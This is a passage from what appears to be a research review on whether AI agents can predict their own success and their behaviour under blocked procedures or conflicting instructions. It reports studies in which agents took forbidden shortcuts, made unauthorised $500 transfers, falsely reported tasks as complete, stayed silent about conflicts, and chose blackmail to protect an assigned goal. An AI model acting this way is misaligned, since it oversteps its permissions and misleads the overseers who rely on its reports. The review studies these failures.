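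The forecasts fell during the work, which brought them closer to the true rates, but they fell about as much on tasks the agent went on to complete as on those it failed. Claude's fell 46 points on its successes and 38 on its failures. A developer who stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped runs that would have succeeded as well as runs that would have failed. The forecasts rose again once the forecaster saw a finished patch.

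Forecasts made before the work tended to distinguish successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made afterwards, although the forecaster had less information. The scores before and after were 0.62 and 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, where guessing scores 0.5. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the forecaster, which then judges how the code looks instead of how hard the task is. In one example, the forecaster gave an agent a 45% chance of adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting and had no external reference to consult. The forecaster raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

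The evidence for this pattern is weak. For GPT, the 95% intervals were 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. For Claude, they were 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. None of the differences was statistically significant, and even if the extra information had no effect, three independent comparisons would all point the same way a quarter of the time. A prompt that told the forecaster to look for bugs improved discrimination for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT, which gives the anchoring explanation some support.

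These are estimates of how well another agent built on the same model would do, because the forecaster was a separate instance. A small check on 25 tasks looked at whether models might rate their own work more generously and found no consistent bias. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points.

### Forecasts by the agent doing the work

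In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempt 499 issues from SWE-bench Verified and estimate their own chance of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on the issues they went on to fix and slowly on the ones they failed to fix, so their discrimination between the two improved at first and then fell below its starting level.

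In Kaddour and colleagues' study, by contrast, confidence fell as the work went on. A second instance whose prompt mentions signs of confusion could be more critical than an agent assessing its own progress, which may explain the difference. The two studies also used different models and tasks of different difficulty, so their results cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

Models are overconfident on short tasks too. Barkan and colleagues also asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems in a single attempt, without step-by-step reasoning. They warned the models that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates to the problems they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones,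 but the researchers found no such trend among Llama or GPT models.

A third experiment tested what models do with such estimates. The models could accept or decline contracts to write short programs, with a gain of $1 for a correct program and a loss of $1 for an incorrect one. A model that succeeds with probability *p* can expect to earn

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

dollars per contract. The researchers chose the problems so that each model could solve half of them. A model that put its chances at 80% would expect to earn 60 cents a contract, but if it accepted every contract it would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 stayed highly overconfident through a series of nine contracts, and its profit remained near zero.

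The models decided sensibly given their estimates. Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off, at each level of earnings so far, such that a model accepted contracts when its estimate was above the cut-off and declined them when it was below. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all decisions. The models were also somewhat risk-averse, so their poor choices came mainly from estimates that were too high.

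This agreement may be partly due to the format. The models wrote their estimate and then their decision in one line, so the decision may have followed from the number they had just written. An agent not asked for an estimate might decide differently. The researchers also used the cut-offs to calculate a utility function for each model. The function always rose with earnings, as it should for a rational agent, but any cut-off between 0% and 100% would have produced that result.

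### Does the forecast fall when the task gets harder?

All these errors could come from baseline optimism. To tell whether agents adjust too little for difficulty, researchers would need the same agent's forecasts and success rates on an easier and a harder set of tasks. Barkan and colleagues limited their agents to 70 tool calls, but chose a limit that would rarely matter, so their results do not show whether agents allow for such a limit.

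Gemini is a partial exception, because its average forecast of 99% could be at most 1 point higher on an easier set. If it completed 60% of the easier tasks, its success rate would fall by 38 points between the two sets while its forecast fell by at most 1, so it would under-adjust by at least 37 points. We can infer little about Claude this way, because its 64% forecast could be up to 36 points higher on easier tasks.

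However, models may under-adjust for difficulty less than people do. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Xu et al. in which models' calibration on multiple-choice questions changed less with difficulty than people's. The same may not be true of agents, whose difficulties often appear only after they have started work.

### Saying beforehand that a task is impossible

A missing tool is a cleaner test than a hard task, because researchers can remove the tool and leave everything else alone. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, did this with tasks from four existing collections:

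1. Run several models on tasks that come with a fixed list of tools, and keep the successful runs.
2. Find the tools that every successful run of a task used.
3. Remove those tools from the list.
4. Ask a model to judge, before it starts, whether it can complete the task, and to reply with a stop signal if it cannot.

This produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and agreed that in about 95% of them no remaining tool could replace the missing ones. The table shows how often five of the nine models in the main test went ahead anyway. BFCL contains function-calling tasks, some of which require only a single call, while τ-bench contains longer customer-service conversations.

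| Model | BFCL | τ-bench | Average of all four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 26% | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29% | 93% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50% | 97% | 74% |

Models that were better at completing tasks were not always better at turning them down. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed the largest share of the original tasks but wrongly went ahead more than twice as often as GPT-5.5.

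These results could show under-adjustment directly. If an agent always completes a task with the tool, its forecast for that version cannot be too high, so its baseline optimism is at most zero. If it also never completes the task without the tool, all of its error under the constraint must be under-adjustment. By that reasoning, an agent's under-adjustment is at least the share of impossible tasks it agrees to start, which is 24 points for GPT-5.5 on BFCL and 29 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

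Both assumptions are open to doubt. The method is supposed to keep only tasks that GPT-5.5 and the other models used to build the test had completed. It kept 107 out of 165 τ-bench tasks (65%), but in the main test GPT-5.5 completed only 19% of the original τ-bench tasks. The assumption that success is nearly certain therefore fails for τ-bench. It is more plausible for BFCL, where GPT-5.5 completed 83%.

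The second assumption fails when a model answers correctly without the tool. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 such cases and found that in 91 the model had given the final answer directly, perhaps because it had memorised the public test data. It is unclear how common these correct answers were. For every model and every collection, the paper's count of them matches the number of impossible tasks that the model agreed to start. Taken literally, this means that no decision to go ahead led to failure, yet the paper also reports how many tokens models used when they went ahead and failed.

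Continuing with a task is also an imprecise measure of what a model predicts. Some models replied with suggestions, such as outside services the user could try, without sending the stop signal. The test counted these replies as decisions to continue, although a model can offer an alternative because it predicts that it cannot do the task.

When one model planned the task and another carried it out, agents went ahead with far fewer impossible tasks. Qwen3.5-122B did so 58% of the time on its own, but only 3% to 4% when it planned for another model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the planner has to work out which capabilities a task requires, which reveals any that are missing. If so, the single agents' error resembles what Poon and colleagues call inattention to barriers, which they found little sign of in people. However, this measure covers only impossible tasks, so a planner that also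 rejected many possible ones would score just as well.

### Noticing a missing tool and stopping

An agent that agrees to start may still discover the problem and stop. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentAbstain* with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is sound and the other contains a single change that should make the agent decline or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it acts on the first and declines or asks on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

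Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of problem. The 17 models passed 67% of these pairs on average, ranging from 38% for GPT-4o to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the sound version of a pair correctly, they always held back on the version with the missing tool. GPT-5.5 did so 78% of the time, close to the 76% of the time it stopped in Cheng and colleagues' test. Each kind of problem has fewer than 40 pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

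Agents did worse when tools failed during the run, with an average pass rate of 56%. They cannot see this problem in the list of tools, so they have to react to it partway through. Across the three kinds of problem that appear only during a run, 74% of the failures to hold back came after a tool had already given the agent the relevant information. In other cases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a payment was missing, then made unauthorised $500 transfers anyway.

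Those transfers show why noticing a missing tool differs from forecasting what one will do without it. "The verification tool is missing" is a correct statement about the setting, and it leaves open whether the agent will stop, ask, look for a substitute or carry on. Other tests have found several of these responses:

- *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that openly available models in particular attempted tasks after researchers had removed tools they needed, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did poorly.
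- *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes agents that invented tools or misused irrelevant ones when no suitable tool existed.
- In the translation experiment from the first section, agents that lost their translation tool turned to other tools.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) included tasks with insufficient information, which were difficult for even the best models of the time. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) explains that in these tasks the researchers withhold a tool and the agent should recognise that it cannot finish. Like the newer tests, ToolSandbox scores what an agent does when the tool is absent and does not require a forecast.

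A good forecast may also depend on which tool is missing. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of how tool use affects models' confidence, distinguishes web search, which can return noisy results, from a code interpreter, which gives definite feedback. An agent without web search loses a source of facts, but one without an interpreter loses a way to check its work, so it may fail more often and take longer to realise it has failed.

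### When the official route is blocked

An obstacle can also change how closely an agent follows its rules. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. The researchers varied one feature of the setting at a time and ran each combination three times per model.

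Agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs (1.9%) when the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 (17.6%) when the researchers blocked that procedure. They completed about 99% of tasks across the versions with a working procedure, but only 12% when it was blocked. Telling agents that the task was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then audited the 86 runs with a shortcut across all versions of the tasks. In 83 of them, the record supported the view that the agent used the shortcut to complete the task, and in 74 of those 83 the agent tried the official route first. Typically, the agent turned to the shortcut after finding that the approved tools did not solve the problem. About a fifth of the 86 runs were not violations, because the rules permitted the shortcut.

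Suppose an agent had forecast, "I would follow the official procedure." That would usually have described its first attempt correctly, even in runs that ended with a shortcut. To predict the whole run, the agent would also have had to allow for the procedure failing. At the rates in this experiment, if the procedure failed in one job in ten, about 3.5% of all jobs would involve a shortcut, and half of those would be jobs where the procedure had failed.

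The researchers measured the models' behaviour but did not collect forecasts, so the experiment alone cannot test for under-adjustment. If the models had forecast that they would never take the shortcut, with or without the block, their under-adjustment would have averaged 15.7 points. The size of the effect may be specific to these tasks, because each one had a usable shortcut when the official route was blocked.

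The average also hides large differences between models. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none, so a forecast of "never" would have matched every one of their runs. But each of those two faced the blocked procedure only 21 times, and even a model that takes shortcuts 13% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of taking none in 21 runs.

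## Do models foresee what they will do when instructions conflict?

Models can often tell that two instructions conflict, but recognising a conflict is a poor guide to which instruction they will follow. Few researchers have asked a model how it would resolve a conflict and then observed what it did, and the closest studies had different results. In a customer-service test, forecasts were almost unrelated to behaviour, while in another experiment a model's stated choice nearly always matched the action it took immediately afterwards. The other studies cover how models behave in conflicts or how they judge them, and suggest several reasons a forecast could be wrong.

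### What a forecast has to settle

Agents meet at least three kinds of conflict:

- **System prompt against user.** *OctoBench* (2026), a test for coding agents, includes system prompts that forbid emoji, or a command that discards unsaved changes to code, and users who ask for them.
- **Stored memory against written procedure.** An agent remembers that a user always deploys software to one server, while the company's instructions name another.
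- **Policy against task goal.** A customer wants a booking changed in a way that the airline's policy forbids.

Developers usually intend the system prompt to outrank the user and the policy to outrank the task, but there is often no agreed order between memory and procedure.

A model can't always correctly predict its behaviour by naming which of two conflicting instructions it will follow, because sometimes it follows neither fully. In an example from *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the system prompt demanded English only and the user demanded French only. The model wrote a long passage in French and then drifted into English.

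Even when instructions have an order of priority, a model can fail to follow it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes between failing to find the relevant instructions, failing to work out which apply, and failing to carry out that decision. A model that predicts its own behaviour by reciting the order of priority does not account for any of these failures.

### How often the higher instruction wins

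*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested models with a single constraint, then with opposite constraints in the system prompt and the user's message. Every model obeyed a single constraint at least 94% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models.

For the model at the bottom of that range, the conflict cut compliance with the system prompt by at least 84 percentage points. A forecast that stayed the same with and without the conflict would miss this drop entirely. For the model at the top, an unchanged forecast would be nearly right. The researchers did not collect forecasts.

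Some models gave the system prompt less weight than its position warrants. For comparison, the researchers also placed both constraints in the user's message. Two Llama models followed the system prompt 29 and 26 points less often than this comparison would predict, and Qwen2.5-7B followed it 15 points less often.

A model that ignores the order of priority can still be easy to predict. According to *Control Illusion* (2025), Qwen always followed the user in conflicts over language, whichever instruction had priority. Wording mattered more for the models in *IHEval* (2025), which did better when the higher-priority instruction was the stricter one than when the lower-priority one was. Predicting those models would require knowing how the instructions were phrased as well as where they came from.

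More recent models handle two levels of priority well but often fail when there are many. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, cites results from ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 agent tasks with up to 12 levels. GPT-5.4 reportedly scores above 99% on conventional two-level tests but got 39.5% of these tasks right. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7%. Accuracy fell by about eight points when the researchers expressed the same order as numerical scores instead of ranks. The prediction "I follow the instruction with higher priority" could therefore be accurate for a model used as a simple chatbot but inaccurate for the same model in a company's network of agents.

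### Asking first and then observing

The τ²-bench airline test in Blandfort and Pawar's study is the closest thing to a direct test. The airline's policy is about 1,300 words long. A simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids, and the software does not stop the agent from giving in.

The correlation between models' forecasts and their violation rates was 0.01 when the forecasts were based on a description of the situation and 0.11 when they were based on the exact test items. When the researchers asked models to weigh the two values at stake, which comes closest to asking which side would win, the correlation was 0.05. As in that study's other tests of harmful behaviour, models on average predicted that they would behave better than they did.

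Each model was tested in only seven situations, with eight conversations in each, so these results are too noisy to show that models have no ability to predict what they will do when instructions conflict.

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) got a more encouraging result with Qwen2.5-32B. They built conflicts in which the model could protect an assigned goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive. They presented the same conflicts in different formats, from a brief choice between two options to a simulated mailbox in which the model had to discover the facts.

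The option the model favoured in the brief choice almost perfectly predicted the tool call it then made. However, the tool call came straight after the choice, so the model may have been following through on its answer. A developer usually needs a forecast for a different conversation, possibly weeks later.

The brief choice was less informative about other formats. Adding a fictional story moved the model's choices towards refusal but largely preserved the ranking of conflicts by risk. Harmful actions became more common when the model had to respond with a tool call instead of free text, and less common when it had to discover the conflict for itself. A forecast based on the brief choice might therefore correlate well with behaviour but still predict the wrong rates.

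Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

harmful rate = share of runs that end in harm or refusal × share of those runs that end in harm

Suppose an agent causes harm in 10% of runs, refuses in 10%, and does neither in the other 80%. Someone who saw only the 10% harm rate might assume that the agent refused in the other 90% of runs. In the researchers' agent settings, low harm rates came mostly from runs in which the agent did neither. A forecast of "I would refuse" could therefore look accurate because no harm occurred, even though the agent rarely refused.

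The model's choices also followed a fairly simple pattern. Jaipersaud and Creager had it compare goals by importance and harms by severity, then used the two scales to predict its brief choices. Adding the effects of goal and harm explained over half the variation in conflicts that the researchers had held back. An outside forecaster with those comparisons could therefore make useful predictions without asking the model what it would do, at least for this model and format.

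### When memory contradicts a procedure

Many agents combine a memory of the user's preferences with "skills", which are files of procedures written by a developer. Both appear as text in the model's context window, often with no indication of which takes precedence. Pandey tested what agents do when the two conflict.

Each of the 52 scenarios contains one contradiction. In one, the memory shows that all the user's past deployments went to an old server address, while the procedure requires a new address. The user then says only, "Initiate the deployment process." A program checks which address the agent puts in its tool call.

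Pandey ran each scenario on three open models, three times under each of three conditions: with the memory closer to the user's request, with the procedure closer, and with an added rule that the procedure takes absolute precedence. Of 1,404 planned runs, 1,383 produced a usable result. The table shows how often the models followed the procedure rather than the memory, without and with the added rule, excluding runs that the program could not assign to either one.

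| What the sources disagree about | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as a server address | 52% → 41% | 81% → 87% | 88% → 100% |
| The format of the reply | 39% → 65% | 32% → 83% | 87% → 97% |
| The method for a task | 48% → 36% | 84% → 92% | 94% → 100% |
| Permission for an action | 77% → 92% | 97% → 97% | 28% → 90% |

Without the rule, a forecaster who always predicted that the procedure would win would be right 67% of the time, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and conflict. Predicting the more frequent winner in each combination would raise this to only 76%. Some of the remaining uncertainty may come from differences between scenarios, which a forecaster could account for by reading the full text.

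In the permission conflicts, the procedure requires an action that the user has forbidden, such as migrating a database without approval. Llama-3.3-70B took the action in 97% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%. General knowledge of how AI assistants behave would not be enough to predict what each model would do, because any single forecast for both would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

Placing the procedure closer to the request also made it win more often, by 6 to 28 points, in all six combinations involving facts or methods. In conflicts over format, the same change made it win less often for both Llama models. A model that predicts its behaviour before the software assembles the context does not know which text will come last.

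The added rule had its largest effect on how often GPT-OSS-20B obeyed prohibitions. The agent avoided forbidden actions in 72% of runs without the rule but only 10% with it, although the rule contained nothing about safety or permissions. The prediction "I would not do something the user has forbidden" would have gone from mostly right to mostly wrong once the developer added the rule. A model whose forecast stayed the same would have missed this 62-point drop.

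Even with the rule, Llama-3.3-70B followed the memory in 17% of format conflicts, and the rule did not reliably help Llama-3.1-8B with facts or methods. Pandey wrote all the scenarios alone and tested no leading commercial models, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents.

### Silence about a conflict

The agent disclosed nothing about the conflict in 89% of the 1,383 runs, mentioned it in 5%, and stopped to ask the user in 6%. In 876 of the 887 runs where the agent acted through a tool, it wrote no text besides the tool call.

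The 89% is an upper limit, because Pandey used a program that searched for certain phrases and could miss an acknowledgement worded differently. The test also examined only a single response. A deployed agent usually writes to the user after a tool returns its result, and could mention the conflict then.

If an agent predicts that it will deploy to the new address and then does so without mentioning the conflict, its forecast was still correct. But its silence removes one way to check the forecast. Although the tool call shows which address the agent used, a user who doesn't know that the memory and the procedure disagree has little reason to look. The record also doesn't show whether the agent weighed the two sources or overlooked one.

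Silence does count against a forecast about disclosure. "I would point out the contradiction and ask" would have described only 6% of the runs.

An agent's later account of what it did may be unreliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a two-week trial by Shapira et al. in which agents with access to email and file systems sometimes reported completing a task when the system's state showed they had not.

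Agents can fail to mention conflicts that they are able to recognise. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as representing both the buyer and the seller. The models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether they could satisfy both roles. While doing a task, they acknowledged it in only 22% of responses, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and did neither in 42%. A developer who relied on the models' answers to the direct question would expect far more warnings than the models gave.

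A prediction by the models that they would balance the two roles would also have been a poor one. They took one side in 45% of responses and compromised in 30%; most of the rest answered for each role separately. Even the compromises often favoured one role, as in the buyer and seller conflicts, where 62% of them favoured the buyer. These figures depend on how another language model classified the answers.

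In *Control Illusion*, GPT-4o models that explicitly acknowledged a conflict between instructions almost never followed the lower-priority one. An acknowledgement made during the task may therefore predict that model's behaviour better than its answer to a separate question.

### Principles in the abstract and choices in context

Developers sometimes ask about a model's principles instead of a particular conflict. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in concrete scenarios that varied one detail at a time.

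In one example, GPT-4.1 said it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. The researchers then put it in control of a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved and hit someone else. GPT-4.1 chose to swerve when this would hit one person, but not when it would hit two. It explained its refusal by saying that swerving would actively harm people who were otherwise not at risk. The same objection applies to hitting one person, so it does not explain the different choices.

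GPT stated its principle in answer to a general question about one life against five. Gu and colleagues count its refusal to swerve into two people as a departure from that principle. Read as a forecast, GPT's answer was right about the case it covered, and the error was in applying it to a different case.

In another example, GPT's answer changed with its role. GPT agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. When a colleague who had contributed 5% less than others insisted on equal bonuses, GPT attributed this to a wish for more money. When the scenario made "you" the weaker contributor, GPT chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure. A principle that a model endorses as an observer may therefore poorly predict what it says when it has a stake in the outcome.

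To measure such shifts, the researchers estimated how often each model favoured a principle across ten wordings of the general question and how often its concrete choices matched that principle. The absolute difference between the two rates averaged 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Part of this difference is probably noise. If a model favoured a principle exactly half the time in both settings, and each rate came from ten independent answers, the measured rates would still differ by about 18 points on average. Absolute differences also do not show whether the models generally claimed to be more principled than they were.

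The researchers excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, although it did make choices in the concrete scenarios. When a model declines to state a principle, its choices can't contradict one, but developers also can't use its answers to predict what it will do.

### Judging an action forbidden and still preferring it

A model may also know which rule applies and still lean towards breaking it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Says Block, Still Acts*, using three open models and scenarios in which a tool call would work but the stated policy forbade it. In one version, the model judged the call by answering ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it chose its next action from a list of tool calls, and the researchers inferred its preference from the probability it assigned to each option.

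The table shows how many times, in 60 test scenarios, each model correctly judged the call forbidden and still preferred it to the alternatives.

| Model | Scenarios out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60 |

One possible explanation is that the model loses track of the policy when it turns from judging to acting. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell permitted from forbidden calls using the model's internal state while it judged them, then applied the classifier to its internal state while it chose an action. At best, the classifier scored between 0.76 and 0.88 at telling the two apart, where guessing would score 0.5, so the model's internal state still held much of the information about which calls were permitted.

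Chen and colleagues found better support for the explanation that the information has little influence on the action. They identified one change to each model's internal numbers that pushed its judgement towards BLOCK, and another that pushed its choice away from the forbidden call. When they applied the first change while the model was choosing, it affected the choice only 1% to 4% as much as the second did. In Gemma, this small effect pushed the choice towards the forbidden call.

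A written judgement had much more influence. When the researchers wrote BLOCK instead of ALLOW in the prompt just before the choice, all three models shifted clearly away from the forbidden call. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that visible text can matter more than knowledge of a rule. After an agent had correctly released an item that resembled a restricted one, it was more likely to release the restricted item too. Writing each item's status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87% of this effect. An agent that forecasts its behaviour at the start of a run cannot see the precedents it will set later.

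The separation of judgement from action suggests how a sincere forecast could be wrong. A model asked whether it would make a forbidden change might judge from the policy that the change is wrong and answer "no". If its action depends mainly on something else, such as the goal of the task, the answer would be a bad prediction even though it honestly reports the model's judgement. This would resemble what Poon and colleagues call overweighting of intentions, except that the model would be overweighting its judgement. Training that strengthened only the judgement could then make the forecast more confident without changing what the model does.

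That remains a hypothesis, because *Says Block, Still Acts* measures models' judgements of whether an action is allowed, not their predictions of what they would do. A model could judge an action forbidden and still correctly predict that it would take it. The models also had no chance to reason in writing before choosing. If an agent first wrote "this is forbidden", that verdict would be in its context when it acted, and the effect of the written BLOCK suggests this might bring the action closer to the judgement.

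## What makes the forecasts more accurate?

Researchers have tried to improve models' forecasts by giving the model more information, asking a different question, letting the model practise, or replacing the forecast with a trial run. Most of these methods make an overconfident model less confident, which can improve calibration, but only some improve discrimination, the model's ability to tell which tasks it will fail. A trial run under realistic conditions can be the most accurate method, but it is also the most expensive for long agent runs.

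### More information

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models forecast their own behaviour better when they saw the exact test items or a record of their own measured rates. A full description of how the researchers measured the behaviour did not help. The study scored forecasts by correlation, which ignores their overall level, so the gains were in discrimination.

Other models made equally good use of a model's record, so Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system could describe itself accurately by looking up its past behaviour, without introspection. To predict its behaviour under a deployment constraint, such as a token limit, the system would need a record of runs under that constraint or a similar one.

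### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Kaddour and colleagues tested two prompts for having a forecaster estimate the chance that a finished patch was correct. The ordinary prompt was to review the patch and give an estimate, while the alternative was to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate, ordinary review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
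| Average overestimate, bug search | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| Drop in forecast for patches that worked | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Drop in forecast for patches that failed | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| Discrimination, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination, bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models became less overconfident. GPT lowered its forecasts about equally for good and bad patches, so it was no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad patches, which is what a real search for bugs should achieve. However, neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09).

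Looking for bugs can make a forecast more accurate, as it did for a patch to Open Library, an online book catalogue. The patch added an identifier to the list of fields that a search retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave this tidy one-line change an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the results. The patch failed. Bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

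For GPT, a simple statistical correction worked better than the new question. Platt scaling takes the original forecast *s* and converts it to

corrected forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

where *a* and *b* are two numbers fitted to tasks whose outcomes are known. It reduced GPT's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug search only reduced it to 0.30. GPT's error was largely an excess common to all its forecasts, and a curve fitted to outcomes can remove all of it. The prompt gave GPT a reason to be more cautious, but no information about how often such patches work, so GPT lowered its forecasts by about a third of what was needed.

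The corrected forecasts are less useful than an error of 0.01 suggests. If *a* is positive, Platt scaling keeps the tasks in the same order, so discrimination remains at 0.58. A forecaster that gave every patch a 35% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated for GPT but useless for deciding which patches to check. Kaddour and colleagues also do not say whether they fitted and tested the curve on different tasks. If they used the same tasks, the true error is probably larger. A curve fitted to runs without a constraint would not correct any under-adjustment.

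When a model tends to rank subjects in the wrong order, reversing its forecasts can improve the ranking. Blandfort and Pawar found that some models rated themselves best at resisting pushback on the subjects where they gave in most. They used some subjects to decide whether to reverse a model's forecasts, then applied that decision to other subjects. For one method, in which models saw the exact questions and compared two subjects, this raised the average correlation between forecasts and behaviour on sycophancy from 0.23 to 0.35. Across all the evaluations, however, the procedure made most methods slightly worse, partly because it sometimes reversed forecasts that already ranked subjects correctly.

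Combining forecasts can also improve calibration while worsening discrimination, or the reverse. When Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of GPT's forecasts from before and after the work, its overestimate shrank to 29 points, but its discrimination was only 0.57. Taking the higher forecast raised discrimination to 0.68, their best result for GPT, but increased the overestimate to 44 points. With only 100 tasks, the differences in discrimination are uncertain.

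### Learning from earlier failures

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from experience within a single conversation. Before each new offer in their contract game, the model saw the earlier contracts, its decisions, any programs it had written and whether those programs had worked. The researchers ran 512 sequences of nine contracts.

Some models learned to decline more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. But its average forecast fell only somewhat, and it got no better at predicting which problems it could solve. The results were broadly similar for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Their profits rose a lot, but they got only slightly better at predicting which problems they could solve. Several smaller models got worse at this. After nine contracts, every model's average forecast was still above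 the true success rate of 50%.

Greater caution can raise profits without improving discrimination if the model can already partly tell the tasks apart. Suppose a model gives half of its contracts a 90% chance and solves 60% of them, and gives the other half a 70% chance and solves 40%. If it accepts everything, it earns nothing on average. If experience lowers every forecast by 25 points, to 65% and 45%, it will accept only the better half and earn 20 cents per contract accepted, or 10 cents per contract offered. A developer who uses a fixed cut-off would get the same benefit by lowering the forecasts directly.

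This form of practice is limited because the model saw the outcomes of only the contracts it accepted. The more contracts it declined, the less information it got about its failures. Barkan and colleagues also switched off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't solve a problem before forecasting whether they could solve it. Models that can reason about their record might learn more from it.

### Training on budget forecasts

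Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast whether a Sokoban run would succeed within its token budget and, if so, how many more tokens it would need. They first showed it 794 examples with correct answers, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers.

The examples alone raised Qwen's accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. The test set was split evenly between runs that could and could not succeed. Qwen got better at telling the two apart, since always answering "impossible" would have scored 50%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and only needed to learn the right format. Its initial score, well below guessing, fits that explanation, but the examples could also have taught it something new. The recorded runs may also have come from a different model, in which case Qwen learned to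 judge Sokoban runs in general rather than its own.

Forecasting the number of tokens was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time. After both stages of training, the model gave fairly narrow ranges that contained the true figure 47% of the time, with midpoints that were typically off by 28%. When the researchers trained the model to give ranges extending 1,000 tokens either side of the true figure, the ranges contained it more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%.

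Results varied by task. The same model, trained separately on each task, reached 57% coverage on Search-R1 and 79% on Warehouse costs. On SWE-bench, the closest of the four tasks to ordinary coding work, coverage was zero. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score, so a developer would probably need new training data for each kind of job. Reinforcement learning without the initial examples failed altogether, because the model's answers were either always "impossible" or in an invalid format.

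Forecasts can save money even when the model hasn't been trained to make them. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model answered "impossible".

| Model | Tokens saved on failing runs | Failing runs stopped early | False alarms during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% of forecasts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
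| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The rule lowered success rates by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points, but the tokens it saves can more than make up for this. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of equal length and succeeds in 60. Saving half the tokens on the 40 failures would leave enough for 20 more runs, and only five of those would be needed to replace three lost successes. However, the savings don't account for the tokens an agent uses to make a forecast after every turn. The savings were also close to zero on Search-R1, where runs were too short for an early warning to matter.

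### Training a model on its own behaviour

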